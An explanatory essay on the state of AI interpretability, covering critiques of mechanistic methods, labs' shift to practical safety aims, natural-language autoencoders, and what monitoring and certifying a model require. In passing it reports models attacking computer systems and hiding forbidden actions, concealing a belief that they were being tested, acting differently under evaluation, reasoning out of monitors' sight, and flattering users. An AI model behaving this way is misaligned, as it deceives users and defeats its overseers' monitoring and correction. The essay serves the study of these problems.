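In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott suggest that even this may rely too much on mechanisms. They argue that nobody is likely to condense a model whose weights fill terabytes into a paragraph that a person can grasp. If a paragraph were enough, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A summary will also leave out the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

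Hendrycks and Hiscott also list several disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. Researchers spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but the parts they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons and adjust them, for example to make a model more honest.

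The point about unusual cases is the hardest to answer. The circuit for choosing a name missed most of GPT-2's mistakes, which is the kind of loss they describe. The argument from file size is weaker because it applies only to a single explanation of the whole model, and parts of a model can be explained without one, as a doctor can explain a fever without a theory of the entire body. Their proposal also needs causal evidence, since a pattern that correlates with honesty may not cause it.

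In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts replies to such sceptics that artificial networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He points out that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things.

That is a reason to keep trying, though the microprocessor was also closed, deterministic and man-made, and the standard analyses explained little of it. Potts also concedes that interpretability hasn't yet come close to making AI safer.

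### The turn to practical aims

In April 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recent breakthroughs had put interpretability on the right track and given it a real chance of success. Since then, two of the leading teams have narrowed their aims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, where a method can visibly fail.

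Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at such unwritten reasoning than the company's earlier models.

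One of the new tools turns a model's activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to describe the activity h in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from the description alone:

h → description → ĥ

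Training rewards both copies when ĥ is close to h. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed someone was testing it but didn't say so.

A reconstruction can be good even when the description is false. If the first copy wrote "tennis" whenever the activity represented cooking, and the second had learned the same swap, the reconstruction would still be perfect. Both copies start out using words normally, which makes such a swap less likely, but the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey says that such tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, although Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them.

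### What each purpose requires

How much someone needs to understand depends on what they want to do. To predict a model's behaviour, a researcher needs an account that works on cases not used to build it, including unusual ones, but the account needn't describe the mechanism. Nobody can try every situation, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out, so developers rely on tests that stand in for real use. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they are being scored respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such tests can help to rank models even when they give the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

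Monitoring requires knowing the monitor's error rates on the kind of activity it will watch. If 100 of a million actions are harmful, a monitor that catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. If it flags only 0.01% of harmless actions, about half of its alarms will be real. A monitor can work without anyone knowing why. But if it detects a by-product of the harmful behaviour instead of a cause, further training could remove the by-product and leave the behaviour.

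Someone who wants to repair a model needs evidence from interventions that the change removes the fault on new inputs, leaves other abilities intact, and keeps working when other components could take over. They often don't need to know the full mechanism. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, OpenAI found the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. Potts notes that, as far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit. Doctors likewise gave Parkinson's patients drugs that raise dopamine without knowing why less dopamine slows movement.

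Certifying that a model won't do something is much harder. If it fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be 0.03%, which is 3,000 failures a day for a model that handles ten million requests a day. Even that estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

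Looking inside a model could in principle do better than testing it, by showing that the model has no means of producing the failure. Finding one harmless mechanism isn't enough, because the researcher would have to rule out every other route that might produce the same behaviour. This purpose comes closest to needing a full explanation. Asked to stake a livelihood on a model's safety today, Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working.
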